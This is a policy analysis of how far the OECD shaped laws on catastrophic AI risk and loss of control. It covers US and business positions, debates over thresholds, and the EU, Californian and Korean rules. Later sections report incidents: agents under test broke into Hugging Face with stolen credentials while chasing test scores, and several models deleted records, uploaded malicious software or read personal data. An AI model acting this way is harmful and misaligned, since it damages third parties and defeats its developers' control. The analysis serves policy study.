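OECD committees discuss drafts in private, so outsiders cannot see which delegation asked for which deletion. They can study only public statements, consultation replies, and differences between successive texts. This evidence overrepresents public objections, such as a vice-president mocking AI safety in a speech, because outsiders cannot see a delegate's private request for milder wording.

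The United States changed its public position more sharply than any other member government, but its objections were narrower than they appeared from the headlines. Business groups' objections were politer and less specific.

### The United States up to the Paris summit

Under President Biden, the United States helped make extreme AI risk a respectable subject for diplomats. It signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK summit of November 2023, in which, according to Schuett and colleagues, 28 governments recognised an urgent need to understand and jointly manage the risks of advanced AI. It set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and officials from NIST and the White House helped chair the OECD's group on AI incidents. Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed requirements on companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶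 operations, ten times the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and spoke about AI opportunity instead, according to Shivaram (2025), reporting for NPR. He added that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He also warned that too much regulation could cripple the industry, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

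Vance also argued that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This was probably his best argument, since a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would bankrupt a new competitor. But none of these remarks addresses whether people could lose control of an AI system. Someone could take that danger seriously and still think that the rules on offer in 2025 would do more harm than good.

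The British government pushed in the opposite direction at the same summit, where its AI Security Institute ran the session on thresholds with the OECD. Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States signed the summit's closing declaration, but British officials objected for a different reason than Vance, complaining that the text did too little on national security. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, a commentary on a later meeting, nevertheless lists the UK among governments that were "abandoning multilateral safety frameworks" for national AI policies. A government can fund research on severe risks while losing interest in common rules about them.

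### What the AI Action Plan said about the OECD

In July 2025 the White House published the US government's AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). A passage on Chinese influence lists the OECD with the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union among international bodies that had proposed AI frameworks or strategies. The White House complained that "too many of these efforts" involved burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, or were influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

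The White House did not say which body had which fault. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the passage as an attack on the UN, the OECD and the G7 alike. That is a fair reading of the tone, but the White House criticised only some of the named bodies' work.

Some of these complaints fit the OECD better than others. China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, so the charge about Chinese companies is much easier to make against the International Telecommunication Union. The OECD's AI standard is not binding, though governments have copied parts of it into binding laws. The phrase "codes of conduct" could well refer to the G7's code for AI developers, which the Biden administration had endorsed. The OECD collects companies' reports on that code.

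The plan that contains the charge about cultural agendas also instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, according to extracts in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security. A year earlier, OECD governments had added two provisions on false or misleading information to the AI Principles. The Trump administration therefore had a clearer reason to dislike those provisions than the clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems.

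The White House did not propose leaving the OECD. It told the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in international bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Because OECD texts need consensus, a country has more power over them as a member than it would after leaving. Routine co-operation also continued. The OECD's policy database shows that a national contact point submitted *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, the day of its release.

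### Severe risk in American policy

The plan also discusses severe risk at length, mostly as a matter of national security. The White House wrote that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to test leading models for these dangers. It also proposed requiring laboratories that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with the government enforcing the rule instead of relying on voluntary promises.

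The White House came closest to discussing loss of control in a section on research. It acknowledged that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, so the model's behaviour is hard to predict. It therefore called for the Pentagon's research agency to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Caleb Withers of CNAS welcomed this because armed forces and intelligence agencies need systems they can rely on. His colleague Janet Egan, commenting on a section about responding to AI accidents, compared AI to nuclear energy, where a few major incidents undid decades of progress.

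The American position differed most from the OECD's on the race to develop AI. In November 2024 the OECD had listed that race as a risk because competitors might neglect safety, while the White House described AI as a race that was "America's to win". An American delegate could hardly support a text that urged countries to slow down together, but could support one on testing whether models can help people make biological weapons.

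In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord goes further than the OECD's reporting framework for AI developers in one respect, because the framework does not require an auditor. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and the companies answer to one government instead of to a common international standard. By that autumn, the administration seemed willing to talk about the dangers of advanced AI as long as it did not have to negotiate the terms with the OECD's 37 other members.

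### What American opposition changed

The OECD's caution about loss of control is hard to attribute to the Trump administration, because two examples of it date from the presidency of Joe Biden, whose government supported work on AI safety. In May 2024, governments inserted the words "as appropriate" in the override clause. The November 2024 report left the controlled training of high-risk models out of its main priorities.

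The later texts show little sign of an American campaign either. The override clause has the same wording in 2026 as in 2024, and the second version of the reporting framework has more questions about AI agents than the first.

Member governments may also influence the OECD's work without ever objecting, which would be harder to detect. Before drafting a report for GPAI, OECD staff have to judge whether its members will approve it. Since the Action Plan, they have known that the United States would probably resist anything that looked like a new regulatory threshold, so they might sensibly spend their time on something else. This could help explain why the OECD has not adopted a threshold, but so could the disagreement among experts, which came first.

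### The ministerial statements of 2025 and 2026

The OECD Council meets at ministerial level once a year. In both 2025 and 2026, the only general statement came from the country in the chair, which issued it under its own "sole responsibility". The table compares the AI passages in the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2025 MCM* (2025) and the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026). (MCM stands for Ministerial Council Meeting.)

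| Subject | 2025, Costa Rica in the chair | 2026, Finland in the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Standards cited | AI Principles and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process | The same two, plus the OECD's Recommendation on quantum technologies |
| Safety | "Safety, transparency, and accountability" in the use of AI | A "safe, secure, trustworthy and human-centred ecosystem" for AI and other technologies |
| Human oversight | Absent | Mentioned along with skills and working conditions |
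| Specific technology risk | None | Technology leakage |
| Catastrophic harm or loss of control | Absent | Absent |

The Finnish chair proposed risk assessment, mitigation and, where appropriate, co-ordinated responses to technology leakage, in which sensitive knowledge reaches rivals. Advocates of AI safety ask for much the same measures against loss of control. Governments evidently accept such measures when the danger is commercial or strategic.

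The chairs were willing to name grave dangers, so diplomatic politeness cannot explain the omission. Costa Rica's statement covers climate change, biodiversity loss, pollution and Russia's war against Ukraine. Finland's covers fuel supplies, critical minerals and economic coercion.

The omission is not good evidence of an American veto either. A chair who writes alone does not need consensus, so Costa Rica or Finland could have included a sentence on severe AI risk even if another member objected. They may have softened their drafts in the hope of a joint text, or they may not have seen the subject as one for economy and trade ministers, whose 2026 meeting was about industrial policy.

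The practical work presented there was also about the economy. The OECD (2026) lists three AI outputs: guidance on due diligence for responsible AI, a pilot of a policy toolkit, and a report that matches its AI Capability Indicators to occupations. The same indicators underlie the OECD's scenarios for 2030, which extend to superintelligence, but for the ministers the OECD used them to study jobs.

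### What business groups asked for

Business at OECD, which officially represents employers, has direct access to ministers. Its chair, Rick Johnston of the bank Citi, led an exchange with ministers at the 2026 ministerial, according to USCIB (2026), the American business council to which he also belongs. He spoke about open markets, fair competition, "sound regulation" and stable policies. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Business at OECD, 2026) reports that the group had addressed GPAI's ministerial council in New Delhi earlier that year. Such access gives a group the chance to influence a text, but does not show that the group changed one.

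In a paper on AI for the Indian summit, Business at OECD called for "risk-based, proportionate and interoperable" rules that build on existing law and avoid unnecessary differences between countries. Little of this conflicts with action on severe risks, since a risk-based system should be strictest where the possible harm is greatest. The request to build on existing law is harder to reconcile with such action, because few laws specify when a company must stop training a model.

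Business at OECD was also involved with voluntary reporting. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) describes the OECD's work on the questionnaire as "informed by leading AI developers", so the companies that would answer the questions had helped to shape them. That probably made the questionnaire more practical, but developers may not have suggested questions they did not want to answer.

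The record of the OECD's 2024 consultation on thresholds contains little from trade associations. *Comments of ACT* is a letter of about a page from ACT | The App Association, which represents small technology companies. The association supported "responsible and pro-innovation governance" and asked the OECD to follow the association's AI policy principles and its framework for dividing responsibility for healthcare AI among developers, distributors and users. The letter itself contains no argument against thresholds. Its two signatories are listed separately among the published participants, which makes the number of groups that replied look slightly larger than it was.

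In the expert survey, private-sector respondents were less keen than others on using compute to pick out systems for closer examination (an average of −0.17 against 0.79, on a scale from −2 to 2) and on telling an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). The private-sector averages may come from as few as 12 people, since all those that Schuett and colleagues reported for this comparison are exact multiples of one-twelfth.

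Participants in the consultation raised the objections to thresholds that businesses usually make. Schuett and colleagues mostly reported them without naming who made them, so some may have come from academics or campaigners.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Twenty-five participants considered training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. One called it a crude measure of what a model can do and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. For example, a company could remove duplicates and low-quality material from its training data and get a better model without crossing a compute threshold.

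A threshold set too low also makes regulators examine many harmless models. One participant warned that setting it too high makes it "a decorative measure".

Nineteen participants nevertheless valued compute because regulators can use it before a company finishes or releases a model. Others liked it because it is a number that outsiders can check, and one called it a "first-line" tool.

This answers much of the objection, as long as regulators use compute only to decide which models to test. It does not cover small but dangerous models, which use too little compute to be selected for testing. Governments need a capability threshold to catch those.

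### Rules based on use

The argument for regulating uses is that the same model can write a birthday poem or suggest a dose of medicine. Health regulators understand the medical use and already have powers over it, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn medicine, banking and aviation at once. Fourteen participants wanted thresholds to reflect where people use a system or how many people it reaches, and one suggested grouping systems by intended use. Some pointed to existing laws on privacy and health data.

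There is also a technical argument for this. One participant observed that AI systems may behave unexpectedly when they interact, which tests of a single model would miss.

But some dangers are not tied to a particular use. A rule about hospitals or banks would not cover a model's ability to copy itself, because no customer buys a model for that. A model could also copy itself in the developer's laboratory, before it had any customers. *Seeking your views*, the post that opened the consultation, refers to governing advanced models "across their entire lifecycle", which begins well before a sale. Rules based on intended use would also do little against terrorists, who will not declare what they plan to do with a model.

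Rules based on use are probably better for most everyday harms, because the people enforcing them know what harm looks like in their field, but such rules are badly suited to loss of control.

### The cost to small firms

A hypothetical example illustrates Vance's point about incumbents. If an outside evaluation cost $2 million, it would add 0.4 percent to the cost of a model that a large company spent $500 million to train, but 40 percent to the cost of one that a start-up spent $5 million to train. The start-up might give up or sell itself to the larger company, leaving the public with fewer developers to choose from.

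One participant replied that compute thresholds protect small firms, because only wealthy developers can afford to exceed them. The start-up in the example would probably stay below the EU's threshold and have no obligations under it. The alternatives are likely to cover more small firms, which is a problem for critics who dislike compute thresholds and also worry about small firms. A capability threshold, for example, applies to any sufficiently capable model, however little it cost to develop.

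The reply works less well for firms that build products on other companies' models. Many start-ups rely on open models, which anyone can download and modify, and the White House praised these models for reducing start-ups' dependence on a single supplier. If a threshold persuaded a large developer not to release its next open model, small firms would have to go without it, even though they had broken no rule. Private-sector respondents tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while other respondents tended to support them (0.52). Supporters can point out that a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it. Both sides are right, so a government would have to choose between more competition and a greater chance of correcting a mistake.

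### Thin evidence of extreme risk

Justifying a threshold requires a convincing account of how a model above it could cause a disaster. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that researchers often fail to provide one and keep much of their work on possible disasters private. A company that might have to delay a valuable product can reasonably ask to see that account.

Supporters of thresholds offered ways to act without a reliable estimate of probability. Ten participants suggested working through scenarios, and 12 suggested expert assessment. In aviation and medical devices, developers must prepare a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, so the regulator does not have to prove that the product is dangerous.

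The experts also supported a principle that other industries use for risks that are neither negligible nor intolerable. Companies should keep reducing such risks unless the burden of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this principle, weak evidence might justify a week of extra tests but not a year's delay. This gives companies some protection against speculative fears, though someone still has to decide what counts as grossly disproportionate.

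Thin evidence is a strong objection to a precise limit on risk, but a much weaker one to a duty to look for danger. Companies also control much of the missing evidence because they run the tests on unreleased models, so they cannot fairly raise this objection while withholding the results.

The evidence has also changed since people replied in 2024. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test. The incident makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a purely theoretical worry, though nobody died and it does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

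### Labour and civil society

Trade unions have a different complaint about the OECD's priorities. TUAC (2026), which represents them there, titled its statement to the June 2026 ministerial "A Workers' Agenda for Industrial Policy". Unions judge AI by what it does to jobs, pay and supervision at work. Finland's statement from the same meeting includes language they would welcome on working conditions, lifelong learning, human oversight and "social dialogue" (talks between unions, employers and governments). It is not known whether TUAC's lobbying put that language there.

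Civil society does not have a single position. The named survey respondents included people from the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, which all work on severe AI risks. Others came from the World Privacy Forum and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which are better known for privacy and rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy was the only organisation to appear under its own name in the list of consultation participants.

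Some participants feared that thresholds for the largest models would draw attention to hypothetical future catastrophes and away from smaller models that already do harm. A biased hiring system or a tool for making sexual images of real people needs little computing power. If a regulator with 20 inspectors sends 15 of them to the leading AI laboratories, the victims of such systems will wait longer for help.

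Supporters of thresholds can reply that courts can compensate someone who wrongly lost a job, but not people killed in a pandemic. That is a good reason to have some inspectors working on severe risks, but it does not show how many are needed. Some participants proposed thresholds based on the number of users, which could direct attention to widely used systems of any size but would still miss a system that badly harms a few people.

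Survey respondents agreed more about who should be consulted. They wanted civil society groups (1.28), companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04) to help set thresholds. Some doubted that the public knew enough about the technology to contribute much. That worry is reasonable for designing a test for self-replication but weaker for deciding how much risk people should have to accept, since engineers have no special authority on that question.

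## How far laws and policies in member countries have taken up the language

Several OECD members now have laws or policies about AI causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. OECD papers had discussed both dangers since 2023, but governments were also hearing about them from AI companies, scientists and one another, so it is unclear how much the OECD influenced these laws and policies.

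### A test for influence

There is a good case that an OECD text influenced a law if the text came first, the two share distinctive wording, the law or its drafters cite the OECD, and the wording can't be explained just as well by a document the drafters were more likely to be working from, such as a report their own government had commissioned.

Shared wording, if it is unusual, is better evidence that a law drew on an OECD text than the order of their dates, which is easy to check but proves little because thousands of documents came before any given law. "Safe and secure" appears in so many government papers on AI that a match means almost nothing, whereas two committees are unlikely to come up with "explicit or implicit objectives" independently. Citations can overstate the OECD's influence, because politicians like to mention international bodies, or understate it, because legal drafters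 often copy without giving credit.

The test will miss cases where an official first heard of a danger at an OECD meeting and later described it in different words. The OECD may still have influenced a law that fails the test, but showing this would require other evidence.

### The definition of an AI system

Lawmakers have readily adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it defined AI as software developed with any of the techniques listed in an annex. The final Act of 2024 drops the list and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is the OECD's wording of November 2023 with small changes.

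EU negotiators reached their deal on the Act a month after the OECD Council adopted that wording. When it announced the deal, the Council of the European Union said the Act's definition followed the OECD's approach. Recital 12 of the Act says the definition should be close to the work of "international organisations working on AI", partly for legal certainty.

The European Commission takes part in the OECD's work, so the EU had a say in the definition it later borrowed. The OECD was partly a place where the EU could settle the wording with the United States and Japan before putting it into law. The OECD still influenced EU law, because the EU would otherwise probably have kept its own definition.

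The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used nearly the same words in its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention's explanatory report credits the OECD's 2023 definition. The US Congress put a close version of the 2019 definition into a law on AI research in 2020, and Colorado and California used the 2023 one in laws they passed in 2024. South Korea's AI law also has a recognisable version, with outputs that influence "real and virtual environments". Japan instead defined AI technology by its ability to substitute for human thinking and judgement.

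Governments readily adopt shared definitions because doing so helps companies that sell in several countries and commits the governments to very little. A government that copies the OECD's definition has decided which systems its law covers, but it can still set any rules for them, or none.

### Severe risk in EU law

Recital 110 of the AI Act, which explains the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, lists severe risks. They include models "making copies of themselves" and events that could set off a chain reaction across "an entire city". Both phrases are in the G7's code of conduct of October 2023. The recital also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the declaration that governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days after the G7 published its code.

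The recital therefore meets the test for the G7 and summit texts. Both came first, the recital's distinctive wording is nearly identical to theirs, and it attributes the list to "international approaches". It does not meet the test for the OECD, whose 2023 survey of G7 governments found mostly other concerns.

Recitals only help courts interpret a law. The EU AI Act's binding articles require providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The OECD has never proposed such a threshold.

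The European Commission's 2021 proposal required that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The OECD adopted its clause on overriding and decommissioning systems three years later, so if one text influenced the other, the OECD probably borrowed from the Commission.

The EU addresses loss of control most explicitly in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that signatories must always assess for their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment,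 self-replication, deception and power-seeking.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control in laws, research and other industries and found no agreed meaning. They considered the definitions in the EU code and the International AI Safety Report the most consensus-based. In the Safety Report's definition, people have no clear path to regaining control, whereas the code's can also cover a loss that people later reverse. The other definitions they quoted as examples came from a US Senate bill, the research organisation RAND, the consultancy Gladstone and two groups of scientists. None came from the OECD, whose Recommendation did not define the term.

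### California's SB 53

Many of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the US state of California. Its governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The largest of these developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

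Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, and would involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. This definition is much more precise than the OECD's 2024 definition of an AI disaster, which depends on whether a community can cope.

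SB 53's definition of an AI model uses the OECD phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", but its provisions on loss of control have no comparable match with an OECD text. According to Stix and colleagues, loss of control had already appeared in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the governor had commissioned. That report is a much closer source than any OECD document.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would assess the likelihood of loss of control. Their definition, which again does not use the OECD's wording, covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, and could include much ordinary faulty software.

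### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

The table below compares the main severe-risk provisions. The last column covers only these provisions, because some of the laws use the OECD's definition of an AI system.

| Law or policy | Date | Provision on severe risk | Definition or threshold | Reference to the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | More than 10²⁵ training operations | None in the list of risks, which refers to "international approaches" |
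| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Signatories must assess loss of control | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None in the definition |
| California SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Developers must report critical safety incidents, including some losses of control | More than 10²⁶ operations; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force January 2026 | Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents | 10²⁶ operations, set by decree | None |
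| Japan's AI Promotion Act | May 2025 | No specific duty | None | Mentions international norms, without naming the OECD |
| UK policy | 2023 onwards | A government institute tests leading models; no general AI law | None in law | Cites the AI Principles for its general approach |

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit, where companies promised to set risk thresholds. The law's safety article is broad enough to cover loss of control but does not mention it. The decree uses the same figure as President Biden's 2023 executive order, so the United States is a likelier source for it than the OECD.

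Japan's law has no penalties and is mainly about promoting AI. It requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, which could well include the AI Principles and the G7 code that Japan had started. But this general reference to norms does not adopt any particular clause from them. If officials had wanted an override rule, they would have had to write one into the guidelines.

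The British government said the five principles in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation built on the OECD's. They cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. The OECD's influence is clear, but it came from the 2019 Principles, which did not mention loss of control. The government took up severe risk separately later in 2023, when it prepared its summit and set up what is now the AI Security Institute.

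### The Bletchley summit and company frameworks

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) describes the declaration as an agreement to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI, do scientific research together and test models for dangers to national security and society.

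Governments then created institutes to carry out such tests. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced that the two countries' AI safety institutes would work together and described this as building on the Declaration. Parmy Olson's column *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* credits the Bletchley and Seoul summits with getting large AI companies to commit to tests with a network of these institutes. Officials who needed wording on loss of control could get it from colleagues examining the models.

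The Declaration's phrase about control and human intent does not resemble the OECD's language, though OECD staff had written about extreme AI risks before the summit and British officials may have read some of that work. There is clearer evidence that the summit influenced the OECD, whose committee cited the summit's discussion of loss of control as a reason for the override clause.

Developers' own frameworks are another, more direct source of the language. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, with safeguards that depended on what its models could do, and other companies followed. Stix and colleagues found that some company frameworks committed developers to test for abilities that could help a model undermine human control. SB 53 and the EU code both require a similar written framework, turning an existing company practice into a legal duty or a formal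 commitment.

A lawmaker could copy the structure directly from the companies that the law would regulate, and the OECD had nothing as detailed to offer. The companies' role does not make the rules weak, because a rule that matches existing practice is easier to follow and stops a company from dropping the practice when money is short.

### The incidents of 2026

All the laws in the table were in force before July 2026, when loss of control stopped being mainly hypothetical. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. The Hindustan Times article *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the agents used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and they were apparently trying to find out how to do well in the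 test.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The Hindustan Times later reported that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. Stuart Russell, co-chair of the OECD expert group, said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

How the case is classified depends on the definition used. It fits the EU code's description of loss of control, because for a time OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It probably falls outside the Safety Report's definition, since people did regain control. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither is known to have occurred in this case. The state's separate category for models that deceive their developers might apply. Under the OECD's 2024 definitions, the case could be an ordinary "AI incident", the same grade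 as a moderately costly online scam, if the intrusion harmed Hugging Face's property.

Between July and September, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during evaluations. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. Human error contributed heavily to these incidents, and better-isolated tests might have prevented them. The models also varied in what they did outside the test environment. An internal research model backed off after compromising unrelated accounts, while an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort, failed, and then read a user's personal information.

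The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, just above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The rise may partly reflect the publicity after Hugging Face, because people report more incidents when they are looking for them.

These events are the obvious explanation for much of what governments said that autumn, though not for laws that came before them. Finland, for example, did not mention loss of control in its statement as chair of the OECD's ministerial meeting in June. But in September its president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which asked for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on systems that failed. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former OECD chief of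 staff, reports that more than 20 other countries backed the proposal and that it included an international agency for the most advanced AI.

Finland's tone probably changed partly because of the setting and partly because of Hugging Face. A meeting of economy and trade ministers is an awkward place to propose a ban on unsafe AI models. Still, when Finland wanted action on loss of control just after chairing the OECD's main annual meeting, it started a new initiative with Norway.

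### The UN panel's report

The United Nations Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a report on AI agents, misalignment and loss of control at the General Assembly in September 2026, using Hugging Face as its main case. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had been present together that summer.

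The panel described loss of control as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain, or stop" an autonomous system. It warned that although people eventually stopped the Hugging Face attack, this did not guarantee that they could keep agents under control. It also said future agents might understand their safeguards and plan around them, in which case tests of today's safeguards would be a poor guide.

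The panel's definition is close to that of the EU code, which came out 14 months earlier. Bengio's roles offer a simple explanation. He had chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, chaired the International AI Safety Report and belonged to the OECD's expert group, so he could have carried the idea between all four organisations. The OECD may have helped by giving him another audience of officials, but he did not need it to learn about loss of control. Press accounts of the UN report mention no OECD role in it.

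### The Paris call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting led to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, focusing particularly on misuse and on risks from autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control".

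In Paris, developers committed themselves to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The reference to internal use was an obvious addition after a summer in which agents had escaped from tests. The commitment's language is stronger than anything in an OECD standard, and more specific about who must act than the OECD's override clause.

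Governments and companies also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results, protect whistleblowers and share information about serious "AI control incidents". But they did not set a common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

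Early accounts differ over who signed. Stanciuc listed six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. The three additional countries are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Seven of the nine countries are OECD members, less than a fifth of the organisation's membership. The United States sent its treasury secretary but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. By the end of the month Macron was claiming the backing of 18 heads of state and government, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also proposed making acceptance of the call's principles a condition for market access, which would give the call some force.

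The OECD attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the declaration refers to it only indirectly, by crediting the Hiroshima process, whose reporting framework the OECD runs. The signatories also credited the company commitments from Seoul, a G7 meeting in Évian, the UN Security Council and the Finnish and Norwegian call. They turned to the international network of safety institutes for technical co-operation on evaluations.

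G7 digital ministers had given that reporting work more explicit credit in May, when they met in Paris six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. They praised the OECD's revised questionnaire as a way to make companies' risk assessments more consistent, and planned talks with the OECD and the network of institutes on comparing such assessments. But they described the risks as misuse, design flaws and cybersecurity weaknesses, and did not mention loss of control. The United States was one of the governments behind the May text, but did not join those that named the danger in November.

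### The case for indirect influence

The strongest evidence of the OECD's influence is its definition of AI. California's duties on loss of control apply to AI models, which the state defines in words that come from the OECD. If a developer argued in court that the law didn't cover its system, the judge would have to interpret those words. The OECD therefore helped determine which systems the law covers, although others identified the danger.

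Officials may also have picked up ideas at OECD meetings and used them at home. AIGO's delegates had a chance to do so in June 2024, when the expert group argued about AGI. At an OECD forum on consumer policy in December 2026, senior officials from Argentina, Germany, Indonesia, Spain and the EU discussed a narrower subject, the risk that AI agents pose to consumers, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Notebook From Paris* (2026). An official who has thought about an agent spending a customer's money without permission is somewhat better prepared for the more serious problem of an agent that ignores its developer.

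It is hard to tell whether a country took its language from the OECD, because officials bring ideas to the OECD as well as take them home. For example, the OECD matched its definition of a serious incident to the EU's AI Act, so a similar definition in another country might come from either. Attendance at OECD meetings shows only that officials had a chance to learn something.

The evidence is better for reporting practice. When the European Commission published draft guidance on serious AI incidents in September 2025, it said it wanted to align reporting with international work, including the OECD's incidents monitor and common reporting framework. This nearly passes the test, because the OECD's framework came first and the Commission cited it. But the AI Act had already created the duty to report, so the OECD could affect only the form of the reports. At least four of the nine companies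 on the Dutch list of Paris signatories had also answered the OECD's revised Hiroshima questionnaire by the end of November. They may have found it easier to promise disclosure in Paris because they already had some practice in it.

The OECD also has an index that measures countries' progress in carrying out the AI Recommendation, and a toolkit for planning national policy. A government that cares about its score has a reason to adopt the Recommendation's ideas. The effect on severe risk would depend on what the index measures, since a country can write a national AI strategy without considering how to shut down an AI system.

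Parliamentarians seem to value the OECD mainly for subjects other than catastrophic AI risk. Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, presented a draft resolution to an assembly of members of parliament from Council of Europe and OECD countries. Its requests to governments include following the AI Principles, and 16 of them concern the labour market, from retraining to collective bargaining. The draft was about the future of work, which explains its focus on jobs. But a committee adopted it on 8 September 2026, when Hugging Face was still in the news, and it shows what many legislators expect from the OECD.

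Stronger evidence of indirect influence would have to come from inside governments. A ministry's drafting notes might cite an OECD paper, or an early draft might contain an OECD phrase that lawyers later replaced. Researchers could ask the officials who wrote a law where they first came across the idea of loss of control, ideally without suggesting answers first. They could also compare countries whose delegates were active in AIGO with similar countries whose delegates weren't. If the active countries adopted rules on shutdown sooner, and had not also been more involved in the safety summits, the OECD's claim would be much more convincing.

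A June 2026 draft from India's central bank proposed that financial firms should be able to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model, according to the Hindustan Times. India takes part in GPAI, and the wording resembles the OECD's override clause. But the EU's stop-button provision is older than that clause, and a bank regulator could easily have thought of an off switch independently. Only the people who wrote the draft could say whether the OECD influenced it.

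The OECD could collect some of this evidence itself. The committee responsible for the AI Recommendation must report on it again by May 2029 and could ask each government which law or rule, if any, it has based on the override clause.
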